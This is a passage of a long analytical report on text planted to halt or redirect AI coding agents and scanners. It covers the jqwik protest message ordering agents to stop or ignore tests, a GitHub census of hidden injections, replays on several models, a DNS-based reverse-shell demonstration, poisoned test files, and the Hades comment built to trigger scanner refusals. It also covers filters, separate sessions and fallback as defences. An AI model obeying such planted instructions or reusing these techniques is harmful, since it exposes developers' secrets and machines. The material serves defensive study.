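Link has argued that generative AI is unethical and called the line "openly communicated resistance". The source code did not disguise the line, since the function was named printMessageForCodingAgents, and the release notes strongly discouraged using the library with coding agents. But Link added an explanation of the mechanism only after Batllet complained. OSnews' *Open source project contains hidden instruction for “AI” agents* sided with Link and dismissed the complaints as AI-generated, while a reader there defended them as respectful and clear. TechSpot also quotes HD Moore, who runs the security company runZero, as saying the change "just seems mean", because it hid the message and probably affected tests that users had written themselves.

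It is uncertain whether any agent obeyed. Playtech's *Experimentul care a păcălit AI-ul*, a Romanian article based on a report in The Register, says that several agents deleted important files, but doesn't name the agents or the projects. The other accounts describe deletion only as a risk. In the one encounter with a named agent, Claude ignored the order.

Link then published version 1.10.1 and advised people to stop using 1.10.0. Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection* reports that the new version includes a message for AI agents, which says they must not use the library and should ignore the results of all jqwik tests. The setting jqwik.hideAntiAiClause turns the message off.

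The second wording is much closer to halting text. An agent that obeyed it while repairing the rounding function could not tell whether the repair had worked. It might reasonably give up, or it might declare the job finished without checking. None of these accounts includes a test of the new wording.

Earlier protests in open-source packages either broke the software or showed people a banner. *Protestware for coding agents* regards jqwik as the first protest with text written for a program to read. The usual scanners are poorly suited to finding this text because they look for things like network calls, file changes and scrambled code, and it was 68 bytes of plain English. Checks on a package's origin don't help either, since the legitimate maintainer released it. A person reading the changes would have noticed the text, but few teams review small updates to a testing library.

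### A census of hidden text on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request that people created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million. They added roughly 47.6 million items from GH Archive, a partial record of GitHub activity that also includes comments, for a total of 142.7 million. They also searched the READMEs of the two million repositories with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

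They first tried searching one month of data for typical phrases, but 116 of the 123 candidates were false positives, many of them from people discussing prompt injection or testing defences against it. So they looked instead for text that GitHub hides from human readers, whatever its wording. In issues, pull requests and comments, this meant HTML comments. In READMEs, it also included invisible characters, text in the background colour, and elements that a page's styling hides.

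After automatic filtering, 4.9 million issues, pull requests and comments still contained hidden text. Most of it was markers for ordinary software or notes to human editors. A fast AI model picked out 34,448 items that might address an AI agent, and a stronger model kept 13,141 of them. Removing template text left 5,251, which people checked individually. They accepted 2,281, in 435 repositories.

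| Purpose of the hidden text | Issues, pull requests and comments | Repositories with such text in the README |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 0 |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 80 |
| Defensive text | 345 | 23 |
| Attacks | 43 | 4 |
| Total | 2,281 | 107 |

The stronger model labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 remaining items as attacks, but the human reviewers agreed with only 32. They found another 11 among items the model had put in a different category, bringing the total to 43, so the model's count was more than twenty times too high. The reviewers could not recover any attacks that both models had missed.

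An agent reading 1,000 random items would have about a 0.03% chance of meeting one of these attacks. But the risk is very uneven: 19 of the 43 targeted repositories belong to six technology companies, and Gemini CLI alone received four attacks. The texts also tend to stay up. When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November, 34 of the attacks were still online and unchanged, some in issues that maintainers had closed, and 329 of the 345 defensive texts were intact.

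The rate of hidden text aimed at AI more than doubled in four months, from 7.0 per million new issues and pull requests in June to 15.4 in September. Nearly all the growth came from projects coordinating their own agents, where the rate rose from 1.9 to 10.1. Without that category, the monthly figures give

98 / 18.9 million ≈ 5.2 per million in June and

155 / 29.4 million ≈ 5.3 per million in September.

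Findings of defensive text peaked at 152 in August and then fell to 77. Attacks fell from 15 in June to 4 in September, but 11 of the June attacks came from one account on one day. These figures are therefore not evidence that people are planting hidden hostile text more often.

### How much of it tries to stop an agent

None of the 43 attacks was meant to stop an agent. Nineteen were meant to steal passwords, tokens or other secrets, 16 to make the agent do a side task, such as starring the attacker's repositories, and eight to forge the agent's verdict on an issue.

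Most of the defensive texts let the agent carry on. Nakibly and Babo found 313 of them in the four months of complete data, 69% of which came from three projects. Of the 313, 56% tell agents to leave one part of a pull request to a person. OpenHands, for example, reserves a section in which a human vouches for the testing. About 32% ask agents to identify themselves, and 4% are traps, such as a request to put robot emojis in the title so that maintainers can recognise machine-written work.

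The remaining 25 texts, about 8%, set other limits on what an agent may change or submit. There is no breakdown for the 32 defensive texts outside the four months. Even if every text in both groups asked an agent to stop, there would be fewer than 60 such requests in 142.7 million items, or about 0.4 per million.

Some of the coordination markers do stop agents from working on an issue, though with the project's consent. In one system, an agent that wants to work on an issue posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. The agent with the earliest claim takes the issue, and the others skip it. An outsider who posted a false claim first might keep every agent away if the software didn't check who wrote it. Nakibly and Babo did not look for such checks in the software, and they saw no attack that copied a project's real markers.

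Text meant to disrupt AI seems to be more common on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found about 15,300 injected texts across 1.2 billion web addresses, or roughly 13 per million. According to Nakibly and Babo, the main motives there were disruption and protecting content. One page instructs the model to print the name of a vegetable millions of times, which could tie up an agent without making it refuse. Another forbids using its content for training, and an agent could comply and still finish its task. The overall rate therefore doesn't measure how common halting text is. The study may also have missed texts with unusual wording, because it searched for known phrases.

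### Attacks that stopped the model anyway

Nakibly and Babo also replayed the 43 attacks on five models. Each model received the issue or pull request and instructions for the attacked agent's job, such as labelling issues or reviewing code. The harness recorded any commands the model requested but didn't run them. Each model responded to each attack twice, once with the original text and once with the HTML comments removed, for a total of 430 runs.

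| Model | Obeyed at least part of the attack | Gave no answer | Gave no answer with the hidden text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, followed the instructions in any of the attacks. Sonnet and Opus never did, but they often failed to do the legitimate work. Some of those failures also occurred without the hidden text. Subtracting them leaves failures in 12 of 43 cases for Sonnet and 16 of 43 for Opus, increases of 28 and 37 percentage points over their failure rates without the text.

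These are the best available figures for how often current models stop after reading text that strangers actually planted on GitHub. They are still rough because each model saw each version only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance. The runs also ended after one response, so they can't show whether an agent would have recovered.

Nakibly and Babo don't say whether the models or Anthropic's safety filters caused the missing answers. A filter seems likely for Opus, which never pointed out an injection, even in the runs where it answered, while Sonnet did so 24 times. Many of the attacks also contained commands for stealing credentials, the kind of material a cybersecurity filter is meant to detect. If a filter was the cause, an attacker who fails to get a token could still unintentionally stop the agent from handling the issue.

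### Outside the census

The census would have missed every documented case of halting text in the earlier sections. It did not cover source code, rule files, commit messages or program output, so it could not have found the Hades comment, a refusal string in a CLAUDE.md file, HERMES.md or the jqwik text. It also did not count visible text, so it skipped code blocks and inline code because GitHub displays them. Kingsbury's refusal string worked only inside a code element, and the census would not have counted the same string in a README's code block. Nakibly and Babo therefore describe their totals as lower bounds.

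The search could have found a refusal string inside an HTML comment. None was reported, but this is weak evidence that none existed, because the classifiers for issues and pull requests screened for injected instructions and could easily have missed a fixed string that gives no instruction.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the repositories or web pages that carry the refusal test string. Searching for its prefix would give a misleading count because it would also match text that wasn't planted. Clawdbot's source code, for example, contains the prefix because the program removes the string from its prompts, as the walkthrough on Traces explains. The search would also match test code, articles about the string and copies of Anthropic's old documentation. Somebody would have to read each match to identify the planted copies, then check whether the string was somewhere an agent would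 read it.

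## How does halting an assistant differ from prompt injection?

A halt is an outcome for an agent, while prompt injection is one way that text can affect it. When an agent obeys a planted instruction to end its session, prompt injection has caused a halt. The refusal test string, however, halted Claude without giving it any instruction, and many injections need the agent to keep working, but for the person who planted the text. The table sorts cases by whether the model acts on the text as an instruction, and by whether the agent stops or does something for that person.

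| | Agent halted | Agent redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Text works as an instruction to the model | A written order to stop | jqwik's order to delete tests and code; setup steps in a clean-looking repository that fetched malware |
| Text does not work as an instruction to the model | The refusal test string, while it worked | Malicious code in a test file, which runs when the agent runs the tests |

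An agent counts as redirected even if it also finishes the user's job. The cells describe what happens in a run, so the same text can belong in different cells for different models. The jqwik order belongs in the top-right cell only when an agent obeys it, and Claude ignored it. When Nakibly and Babo replayed hidden GitHub attacks, Opus 5.5 never obeyed one but often gave no answer, so attacks meant to redirect an agent may have halted it instead.

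### The clean-looking repository

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a demonstration by 0DIN, an AI security team at Mozilla. A developer copied an unfamiliar repository and asked Claude Code to get it running. Claude Code read the setup notes, installed the required packages and tried to start the program. The program stopped with an error message that gave the command for initialising it, and Claude Code ran that command.

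The command started a setup script, which looked up a DNS text record, a short text that a domain's owner can publish and change at will, and ran its contents as a command. This opened a reverse shell, a connection that let the attacker run commands on the developer's machine. The terminal showed only that the platform was initialising and then that the environment was ready.

Hall and Engelbrecht overstate their case when they claim that every file in the repository passes review and that no scanner would ever catch the attack. The malware is not in the repository, but the setup script openly runs whatever text it downloads, and a careful reviewer could object to that without knowing what the text will be. An agent that opened the script before running it might notice too. Hall and Engelbrecht also describe only one demonstration and don't give the number of runs or the model version, so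 it shows that the attack can work but not how often.

They call the attack indirect prompt injection, and eWEEK's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) also treats it as prompt injection. The setup steps worked as instructions, so they are in the top row of the table. The narrower definition of prompt injection, though, requires that neither the user nor the operator gave the instruction. This user had asked Claude Code to get the project running, which normally means following its setup notes. Anyone who followed the notes by hand would have opened the same shell.

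The poisoned test file at the bottom right depends even less on the model, which doesn't have to read the planted code or be misled by it, because running the tests runs the code. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted such code in the test or configuration files of 20 real repositories and checked whether it sent a secret to a server they controlled. With OpenAI's Codex and GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the assistant to run the tests, and in 8.6% when the user asked it to fix a bug.

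### What the text has to achieve

To steal a key through a planted instruction, an attacker needs several things to go right. The model has to read the text and act on it, the harness has to allow the command, and the command has to reach the attacker's server. A halt can come from any one of several components. If the events are independent, with p for the chance of each step in a theft and q for the chance that each component stops the work, then

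P(theft) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ and

P(halt) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃).

Suppose the theft takes four steps and each succeeds 70% of the time. The whole theft then succeeds about 24% of the time. Suppose also that a halting text has a 10% chance of triggering each of three components, say the model's judgement, an input filter and an output filter, and that any one of them can stop the run. The text then stops about 27% of runs. These numbers are invented, and real components often react to the same features of a text, which would lower the 27% figure. The theft can also succeed much more often than in this example. eWEEK cites a study in which attackers got malicious commands to run in GitHub Copilot and Cursor with success rates as high as 84%.

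Stealing a key through prompt injection is in one respect easier than halting an assistant. The injection only has to work briefly, because the thief can use the key until its owner revokes it, whereas a halt is useful to an attacker only while it lasts.

The attacker's gains also differ. In the 0DIN demonstration, the attacker could read every password and access key in the developer's environment, install a backdoor, and replace the malware later by editing the DNS record. Someone who halts an agent gets no access and only stops some work from being done. That may be worth a lot if the work was a security check, but very little if it was a rounding fix.

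Theft by prompt injection works best when the user's terminal looks normal, as it did in the demonstration. A halt leaves work undone, which somebody will usually notice, but the cause can stay hidden, as it did for Tom's operator.

Malware authors have tried both approaches on AI scanners. Koi's *Two Years, 17K Downloads* describes an npm package with an unused line of text that tells the reader to forget everything it knows and claims that the code is legitimate. This works only if a model accepts the claim, and Koi's scanner flagged the package because of that line. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a larger test, in which researchers took scripts they knew were malicious and added comments with similar reassurances for AI. Over 18,400 calls, the effect depended on the class of model and on how much of the file consisted of comments. The Hades comment takes the opposite approach,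 since it works only if the system reading it treats it as alarming.

### What to call the Hades comment

Most of the coverage describes the Hades comment as prompt injection. WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* (2026) attributes the term "indirect prompt injection" to researchers, presumably Socket's, and Zscaler uses "prompt injection" in its timeline of the campaign. Tom's Hardware's *Hades malware campaign now tricks AI bots by injecting text* also uses the term, but it attributes the halt to safety mechanisms that the weapons request triggers.

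Socket's own descriptions are more exact. In the passage that Schneier reprinted, Socket distinguishes "fake system instructions" from "policy-triggering content", and the Hades comment contains both. Socket also lists prompt injection and safety-triggering comments separately in its summary of a later npm package.

Cohen uses the term "prompt injection" broadly because a scanner typically pastes the suspect file straight after the analyst's instructions, and the model can't reliably tell where the instructions end and the file begins. Cohen calls that weakness prompt injection, so by this definition an attacker who exploits it has carried out an injection even if the model never obeys the planted text.

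Accounts differ on whether to describe the refusal test string as injection. After the string had ended Tom's sessions, clawtom wrote "No injection required". Frichette calls the string an integration risk, but he also says an attacker can "inject" it into a prompt and advises developers to treat it "like any other injection trigger". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Frichette is discussing how the string gets into the context, while Tom's post is about whether the model has to follow an order once the string is there.

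OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, defines prompt injection broadly enough to cover all of these cases. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* applies the term whenever prompts alter a model's behaviour or output "in unintended ways", even if people can't see the text. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives a similar definition for the August 2026 edition, in which the input changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. Neither definition requires the model to mistake the text for an instruction. The test string would probably count, since Anthropic intended the refusal but Tom's operator did not. SC Media describes the attack more narrowly, as manipulating the instructions a model receives, which the test string doesn't do.

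OWASP mentions denial of service in a separate entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, but halting text fits it badly. The entry concerns applications that allow excessive and uncontrolled use of a model, which can overload a service or run up its costs, whereas a refusal ends the output early. The web page that tells a model to print a vegetable's name millions of times fits the entry much better. A developer who looks up denial of service on this list will therefore find advice on quotas, which would not have helped Tom.

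The Hades comment is a hard case for every one of these names, because its author wrote it as an instruction but apparently wanted a refusal. According to Tom's Hardware, the weapons request follows a claim that the model is running in an unrestricted mode without safety guidelines. (Obedience might suit the attacker too, since a model that is busy describing weapons isn't reporting malware, but a refusal is much likelier.) The comment could halt a scanner in at least three ways:

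- The model takes the weapons request as its task and refuses it. This is prompt injection even in the narrow sense, because the model has mistaken the file's author for somebody entitled to give it work.
- A safety filter reacts to the subject before the model has acted on anything. Here "no injection required" is correct, and the press's term describes only how the comment is written.
- The model recognises an attempt to manipulate it and declines to go on with the file. The injection has failed, but the scan has stopped anyway.

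Frichette's term is useful in all three cases, because the malware gets through only if the scanner's developer treats a missing verdict as a clean one. But the term doesn't identify which component stopped the scan. It also fits the test string better than it fits Hades, because Anthropic intended the string to cause a refusal every time, whereas blocking a legitimate malware analysis is a filter error that the scanner's developer can't correct. All three cases meet OWASP's definition, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

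Two edits to the comment would help separate the causes. One is to rewrite the weapons request as a plain description of the same subject. If the scan still stopped, the comment wouldn't need to be an instruction to stop it. The other is to keep the fake system instructions but replace the weapons request with a harmless one. If the scan still stopped, the attempt at manipulation would be the likelier cause.

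### Why a model that ignores orders can still halt

What the attack is called matters most when someone chooses a defence. Providers train models to ignore orders embedded in files and web pages, which teaches the model to take the source of an instruction into account. A separate safety filter checks whether the text resembles something forbidden. Training the model doesn't change the filter's parameters, so the filter will score the Hades comment exactly as it did before.

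Let F be the chance that the filter stops a run after the agent reads a planted text, and M the chance that the model stops it if the filter has let the text through. Then

P(stop) = F + (1 − F) × M.

Suppose, for illustration, that a filter stops a run with probability F = 0.2 and the model itself stops with probability M = 0.3. The text then stops 44% of the runs that read it. Training that cuts M to 0.05 lowers this to 24%, and even if the model never stopped, the filter would still stop 20%. If the text is only an order to stop, on a subject that filters don't block, F is close to zero and the same training prevents most of the stops.

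Even a model that spots the comment might set off a filter. It may quote part of the comment to warn the developer, and a filter that checks the model's output could then block the warning.

### When detection ends the session

Some defences look for injections and end the session when they find one. This protects the developer's keys, but it also means an injection can halt the assistant even when the model ignored it, or would have, and could have finished the job.

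It also makes the agent easier to stop. The planted text only has to be an injection the detector recognises, even if it wouldn't persuade the agent, so a crude, well-known one should work best. Improving the detector makes the halt more reliable. If a detector catches 95% of texts with a certain wording, planting that wording will end about 95% of the sessions that read it.

Harmless files cause trouble too. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless file in a thousand, a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and an agent reads 500 files in a session. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

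1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39.

About 39% of harmless sessions would end early. To reduce that to 1%, the detector would have to raise no more than about one false alarm per 50,000 files.

False alarms in a real repository would cluster, because its files share authors, vocabulary and often whole passages. The example averages half a false alarm per session. If false alarms came ten at a time, the average would be the same, but only about 5% of sessions would contain any. The stoppages would then fall on fewer projects, such as a library of injection examples or a manual on AI security, where the agent might stop in almost every session.

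Real attacks are so rare that most alarms would be false. Nakibly and Babo found 43 hidden attacks in a census of 142.7 million GitHub items. A detector with the same 0.1% error rate would flag around 142,700 harmless items, or more than 3,000 for each attack, even if it caught all 43. Ending the session might still be right for an agent that holds the passwords to a bank's live systems, but it probably does more harm than good for one that fixes rounding errors in an isolated copy of the code.

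### What agents do when they spot an injection

An agent can also refuse the planted instruction and carry on with the user's task. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of runs in which an agent could have done this. A skill file is a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. The researchers took 471 attack commands from a public collection and had each of six language models write a harmless-sounding description for every command, producing 2,826 skill files. Every file presented its command as a mandatory step to run before any coding.

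The tests used Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In each test, the agent was asked to build a simple web app in a repository that contained one of the files. All its actions were approved in advance, and it had a 120-second limit.

| What the agent did with the planted step | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Declared that it would run it, or reported running it | 2,705 | 2,081 |
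| Never mentioned it | 44 | 377 |
| Mentioned it without committing to it or refusing | 50 | 186 |
| Declined it as irrelevant to the task | 0 | 74 |
| Refused it as unsafe | 17 | 95 |
| Completed runs | 2,816 | 2,813 |

The agents explicitly refused in 112 of 5,629 completed runs, or 1.99%. The counts in the first row are mostly based on what the agents declared, since Yang and colleagues could confirm in only one case that the command had run. They attribute this to the time limit and the restricted test environment.

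The 1.99% is not a rate of halted sessions, because an agent can refuse one step and still plan to finish the job. In one of the refusals that Yang and colleagues print, Qwen Code found that the setup script would delete the whole file system, refused to run it, and planned to build the app without it. In another, it refused a script that would have read a system file of user accounts, and again kept the app on its to-do list.

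Two examples are too few to show how often that happened, and Yang and colleagues do not count how many agents finished the app after refusing. Such a count would be hard to interpret anyway, because they set the time limit to give the agent time to decide on the planted step, not to finish the app. Even if all 112 refusals had ended the session, explicit refusals would have halted about 2% of runs.

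Text meant to halt an agent would probably provoke more refusals than these files did, because Yang and colleagues disguised their commands as routine setup, while halting text usually has to be conspicuous. The results come from one task and two agents, neither of them Claude Code or Codex. The study also excluded 24 runs with empty transcripts, which the researchers traced to rate limits and capacity errors. Excluding them is sensible when measuring obedience, but a study of halting would have to examine such runs closely, because a block by a safety filter could also leave an empty transcript.

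Zhu and colleagues included Codex and Claude Code in their study. They recorded an alert whenever the agent flagged the planted content as suspicious, warned the user or refused to carry out the planted instruction, so their alert rate doesn't measure how many runs ended. Adding security rules to Codex's instructions produced more alerts but didn't clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the alert came after the malicious code had run. If the harness had ended the session at that point, the developer would have lost the secret and the rest of the work.

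## What keeps an assistant working when it meets such text?

People who run a coding agent usually can't change the provider's filters or the model's training, but they often control the program around the model. They can use that program to choose what text enters the context, how much work shares one conversation and what happens after a refusal. Each of these choices helps against only some kinds of halting text.

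### Removing known strings

The simplest measure is to replace any known halting string before the model receives the text. Tom's operator did this after an editor posted the refusal test string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page. clawtom then proposed a similar filter for NanoClaw, the program Tom ran on. The filter is a hook, a function that the harness calls at a fixed point in its loop, here after a tool returns a web page or search results.

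A day after proposing the change, clawtom corrected the field names that had kept the filter from working. The reviewer had also objected that the filter looked only for the exact string, so different capitals, extra spaces or look-alike letters would get past it. The corrected filter ignores capitalisation but still misses the other variants. This may matter little, because Anthropic's side presumably looked for the exact string too, so a variant that escaped the filter would probably not have caused a refusal. A bigger gap is that the hook cleans only web material, so the string could still arrive in a source file, a command's output or a rule file that the harness loads without a tool call.

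The filter in OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, had a different gap. According to the AI-written walkthrough on Traces, it cleaned the current prompt but not the earlier conversation, so a copy already in the history would still have reached Claude. The project's test of the filter was also weak, because it sent the string's opening words with a random ending and checked that Claude answered "ok". If Anthropic's systems reacted only to the full string, the test would have passed even with the filter switched off. OpenClaw's current documentation on cleaning up conversation history, *Transcript hygiene*, lists no filter for the string. The filter may have been removed or may be in another part of the program.

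String removal also works only against text someone has already identified. A filter could delete an exact copy of the Hades comment, but an attacker can reword the comment and keep its meaning. A filter would have done little about HERMES.md, because users didn't know the name caused trouble until it had cost them money. Claude Code also put the commit messages into the system prompt, where a hook on tool results could not have removed them. Replacing text can also damage files, because an agent that rewrites a whole file from a cleaned copy may save the placeholder instead of the original text.

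### Reading outside material in a separate process

In the blog post about the Wikipedia attack, clawtom suggests fetching pages in a separate process. If a page stops that process, the main agent never receives the page. But a program that only downloads pages would not stop at a refusal string and would pass it on intact. The separation works only if another model reads the page first and returns a summary or an answer.

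With that addition, the measure can contain every kind of halting text, including a written order to stop, as long as the summary doesn't repeat it. It helps little when the main agent needs the original text. For example, an agent fixing a rounding function has to see the function's code, and will usually see the comment beside it too.

Developers also need to handle refusals from the reading model separately. Anthropic warns that a fallback setting on the main request does not carry over to model calls made inside a tool. One turn can produce several refusals, from the agent and its subagents, so Anthropic advises developers to set a retry limit for each request instead of one for the whole session.

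### One bad file among 200

Suppose an AI reviewer has to check 200 files for malicious code, and one of them contains a comment that always triggers a safety filter. If the reviewer checks them all in one session, it finishes the files before that one and none after it, because the comment stays in the session's history. The table shows how many files get a verdict if the reviewer saves each verdict as it goes.

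| Arrangement | Bad file comes first | Bad file in a random position (average) |
|---|---|---|
| One shared session | 0 | 99.5 |
| 20 sessions of ten files each | 190 | 194.5 |
| 200 separate sessions | 199 | 199 |

An attacker can aim for the first column by choosing a file name that sorts to the top. A reviewer that writes a single report at the end would produce nothing in a shared session, wherever the bad file was. Several bad files make things worse. With m of them in random positions among N files, a shared session finishes on average

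(N − m) / (m + 1)

files before it meets one. Three bad files among 200 would leave about 49 verdicts, compared with 197 from separate sessions.

Separate sessions don't have to cost more than a shared one. If the standing instructions take 5,000 tokens and each file takes 1,000, then 200 separate sessions send 1.2 million tokens to the model. A shared session resends its whole history with every file, for a total of 21.1 million, although providers charge less for repeated text that they have cached. But an assistant that reviews one file at a time can't detect a problem that involves two, such as a harmless-looking function that becomes dangerous because of how another file calls it. Grouping related files is a reasonable compromise. If one group of ten halts, the program can rerun its files one by one, which takes 30 sessions in total and leaves only one file without a verdict.

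Anthropic's batch service keeps requests separate in this way, but it doesn't support automatic fallback on the server. A batch request that specifies fallback returns an error, so the developer has to collect the refused files and resubmit them to another model.

Olejnik recommends recording the remaining file as "assessment incomplete". Nobody has checked it, so there is no basis for calling it safe, and the refusal itself may be a reason for suspicion. Suppose that 1% of files are malicious, and that the reviewer halts on 30% of malicious files but only 0.5% of harmless ones. The chance that a file which halted the reviewer is malicious is then

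(0.01 × 0.3) / (0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 0.38.

A program that recorded files as safe when the reviewer halted on them would be wrong 38% of the time, even though only one file in a hundred is malicious. A halt is much weaker evidence where filters often stop harmless work, as they did with routine biology. If the reviewer halted on 10% of harmless files, the chance that a halted file was malicious would fall to about 3%. The review would still be incomplete, but the halt would be weak evidence that the file was dangerous.

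Recording a refusal as a failure is also a mistake. *Fallbacks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers refusals in Inspect, the institute's software for testing models. By default, a task that ends in a refusal typically scores zero, the same as a task the model attempted and got wrong. Testers can make Inspect report an error instead, but the whole evaluation then stops at the first refusal unless they also tell Inspect to continue after errors.

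### Detecting the stop

A program has to detect a refusal before it can recover from it. If a safety filter caused the refusal, the program only needs to check for the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, now provides the stop reason with the final result, so programs no longer have to scan the response for it as it arrives. The program should check the stop reason rather than the refusal's category, which can be empty. It should also discard any partial answer, since an unfinished security review may include the reassuring findings but omit the problems.

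Anthropic suggests counting the refusals and, separately, the responses that a substitute model completed, then raising an alert when the two counts diverge. If refusals continue in a session, Frichette would also quarantine that session until somebody has cleaned it.

None of this detects a refusal that the model writes as ordinary text, or an agent that follows a planted instruction to stop. The program can catch both by checking for the result it needs. If a reviewer must return "safe" or "unsafe" in a fixed format and returns neither, it has not finished, whatever the stop reason. After a bug fix, the harness can rerun the failing test. These checks show that work is missing, but not why. Checking for a verdict also fails if the planted text causes the model to return a false "safe", although that is no longer a halt.

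### Removing the text before a retry

A retry with the same history will usually fail again, as security researchers found in April 2026. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Tim Becker tried to resume several sessions in which he had been developing exploits and got the same error each time. Nobody had planted text in these sessions, but even a simple follow-up message could fail because of something earlier in the conversation, and researchers had to start over.

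Clearing the whole conversation removes the text along with everything else the agent has learned. Removing only the item that contains the text preserves more of the agent's work but is harder to do correctly. In a coding agent, halting text often arrives as the result of a tool call, and some providers reject a conversation in which a call has no result. The program should therefore keep the result and replace its contents with a short note that it withheld the file.

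OpenClaw's existing clean-up wouldn't do this. It drops empty replies from failed turns but keeps completed tool calls and their results, so a halting file would stay in the history. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the saved reasoning of newer Claude models also carries a signature tied to the conversation before it, so Anthropic may reject a request if a program changes an early turn and sends the later reasoning back unchanged. This matters most when the text has been in the conversation for a while, for example because only the model's later output triggered the filter.

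Cleaning the history doesn't stop the agent from opening the same file again. The harness has to record which file caused the refusal and withhold it, or a person has to edit the file. If the text is in a rule file, someone has to change either the file or the harness's settings.

### Switching to another model

In October 2025, Anthropic advised developers who often got refusals from Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 to try the older Sonnet 4. Its apps, including Claude Code, now switch automatically from Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to another model when a filter flags a request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the filters check everything the model reads, including files and web results, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. If a cybersecurity filter flags a request to either model, the app switches to Opus 4.8. For some biology requests,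 it switches from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5.

The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the substitute model until the user switches back. If the flagged text is still in the history, switching back may trigger the filter again. Users can turn automatic switching off, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation, which would halt an agent that nobody is watching. Developers who use the API have to enable fallback themselves. They can let Anthropic choose the substitute model or list up to three models to use.

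The substitute model is usually weaker. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists the models that may take over a refused request, such as Opus 5 for Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5 for Sonnet 5.5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026), several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Planted text that triggers a filter might therefore fail to stop an agent but still leave a less capable model running it for the rest of the session.

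The substitute may also refuse, since Opus 4.8 has its own filters. Another company's model may be a better choice. In Cohen's test, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the file that every Claude setup blocked. However, the developer then has to send the code to a second company or run a model locally.

Only a safety filter triggers automatic fallback, so fallback does not occur when the model itself declines or obeys an order to stop. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also does not fall back when an organisation's own policy check has denied the request.

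Anthropic also recommends no substitute when a filter detects an attempt to extract the model's private reasoning. Harmless tools can trigger this filter, for example by asking for a "reasoning" field in the output. The wording may be in a skill file or a tool description, so an outsider who wrote one of these could cause a refusal that the default fallback would not fix. The developer has to find the wording and change it. Retrying without changing it would also cost money, because Anthropic charges for refusals in this category and in biology even when the model has produced no output. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity refusals that come before any output.

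### Why verifying the user isn't enough

Some companies relax their filters for users with a legitimate need. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program for research organisations. Opus 5.5 is not yet part of the cyber programme, but organisations that already use Opus 4.8 through it can use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives verified security workers GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less of their work, according to *A JavaScript Comment That Made AI Security Scanners Give Up on Analysis* (2026), an essay about the Hades comment.

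The essay points out that these programmes establish who is using the model, but not what a particular passage is doing in the request. The companies don't publish how they adjust their filters, but the score and cutoff used by public filters make the problem clear. Let s be the score that a text x gets for one forbidden subject, and t(u) the cutoff for user u. The request goes through if

s(x) < t(u).

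Verifying a user can raise the cutoff t(u), but it doesn't change the score s(x). The filter still has no information about whether the user wrote the dangerous passage or found it in a suspicious file. A cutoff high enough to pass every such file would also pass the same user's direct request for the same material.

Verification may also cover the wrong subject. A malware analyst would apply for fewer restrictions on cybersecurity, but the Hades comment is about biological and nuclear weapons. Verified access might let the analyst discuss the malware without changing the filter that reacts to the comment. Verification would help more if the malicious code itself had caused the refusal, a possibility Cohen's test did not rule out.

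Developers could label the file as material for analysis, and a model may take the label into account. But a filter can't rely on the label alone, because anyone seeking help with a weapon could add the same label to a request. A provider might accept such labels from software run by verified organisations. That would combine information about the user with information about the passage, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes its programme as working this way.

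### Conventional tools and people

For malware scanning, the essay proposes giving the model a smaller role. A parser, a program that breaks code into its parts, first separates the comments from the code. Conventional tools then examine the code for signs such as hidden decryption or unexpected network connections, while the model receives the comments, labeled as untrusted. If the comments make the model refuse, the findings about the code remain. This would have worked well against Hades, where the weapons text was in a comment.

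The essay also proposes that every refusal trigger further checks. The scanner would send the file to conventional tools and to a sandbox, an isolated environment that runs the program and records what it does. If those checks also found something suspicious, the file would go to a person for urgent review. The essay proposes that the log identify the lines that caused the refusal, but Anthropic's refusals contain only a category and a short explanation, so the scanner would have to find the lines by removing parts of the file and trying again.

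To do all this, a company needs a parser for each programming language, a way to combine results that disagree, and enough staff to check the remaining files. One file in 200 is easy to check by hand, but in a biology project where the filter stopped 20% of harmless files, someone would have to read about 40 in every 200.

Conventional scanners can't replace a coding agent that is repairing a bug. If a comment halts the repair of the rounding function and the agent reports that it has stopped, a developer can delete the comment and start a new session within a minute or so.
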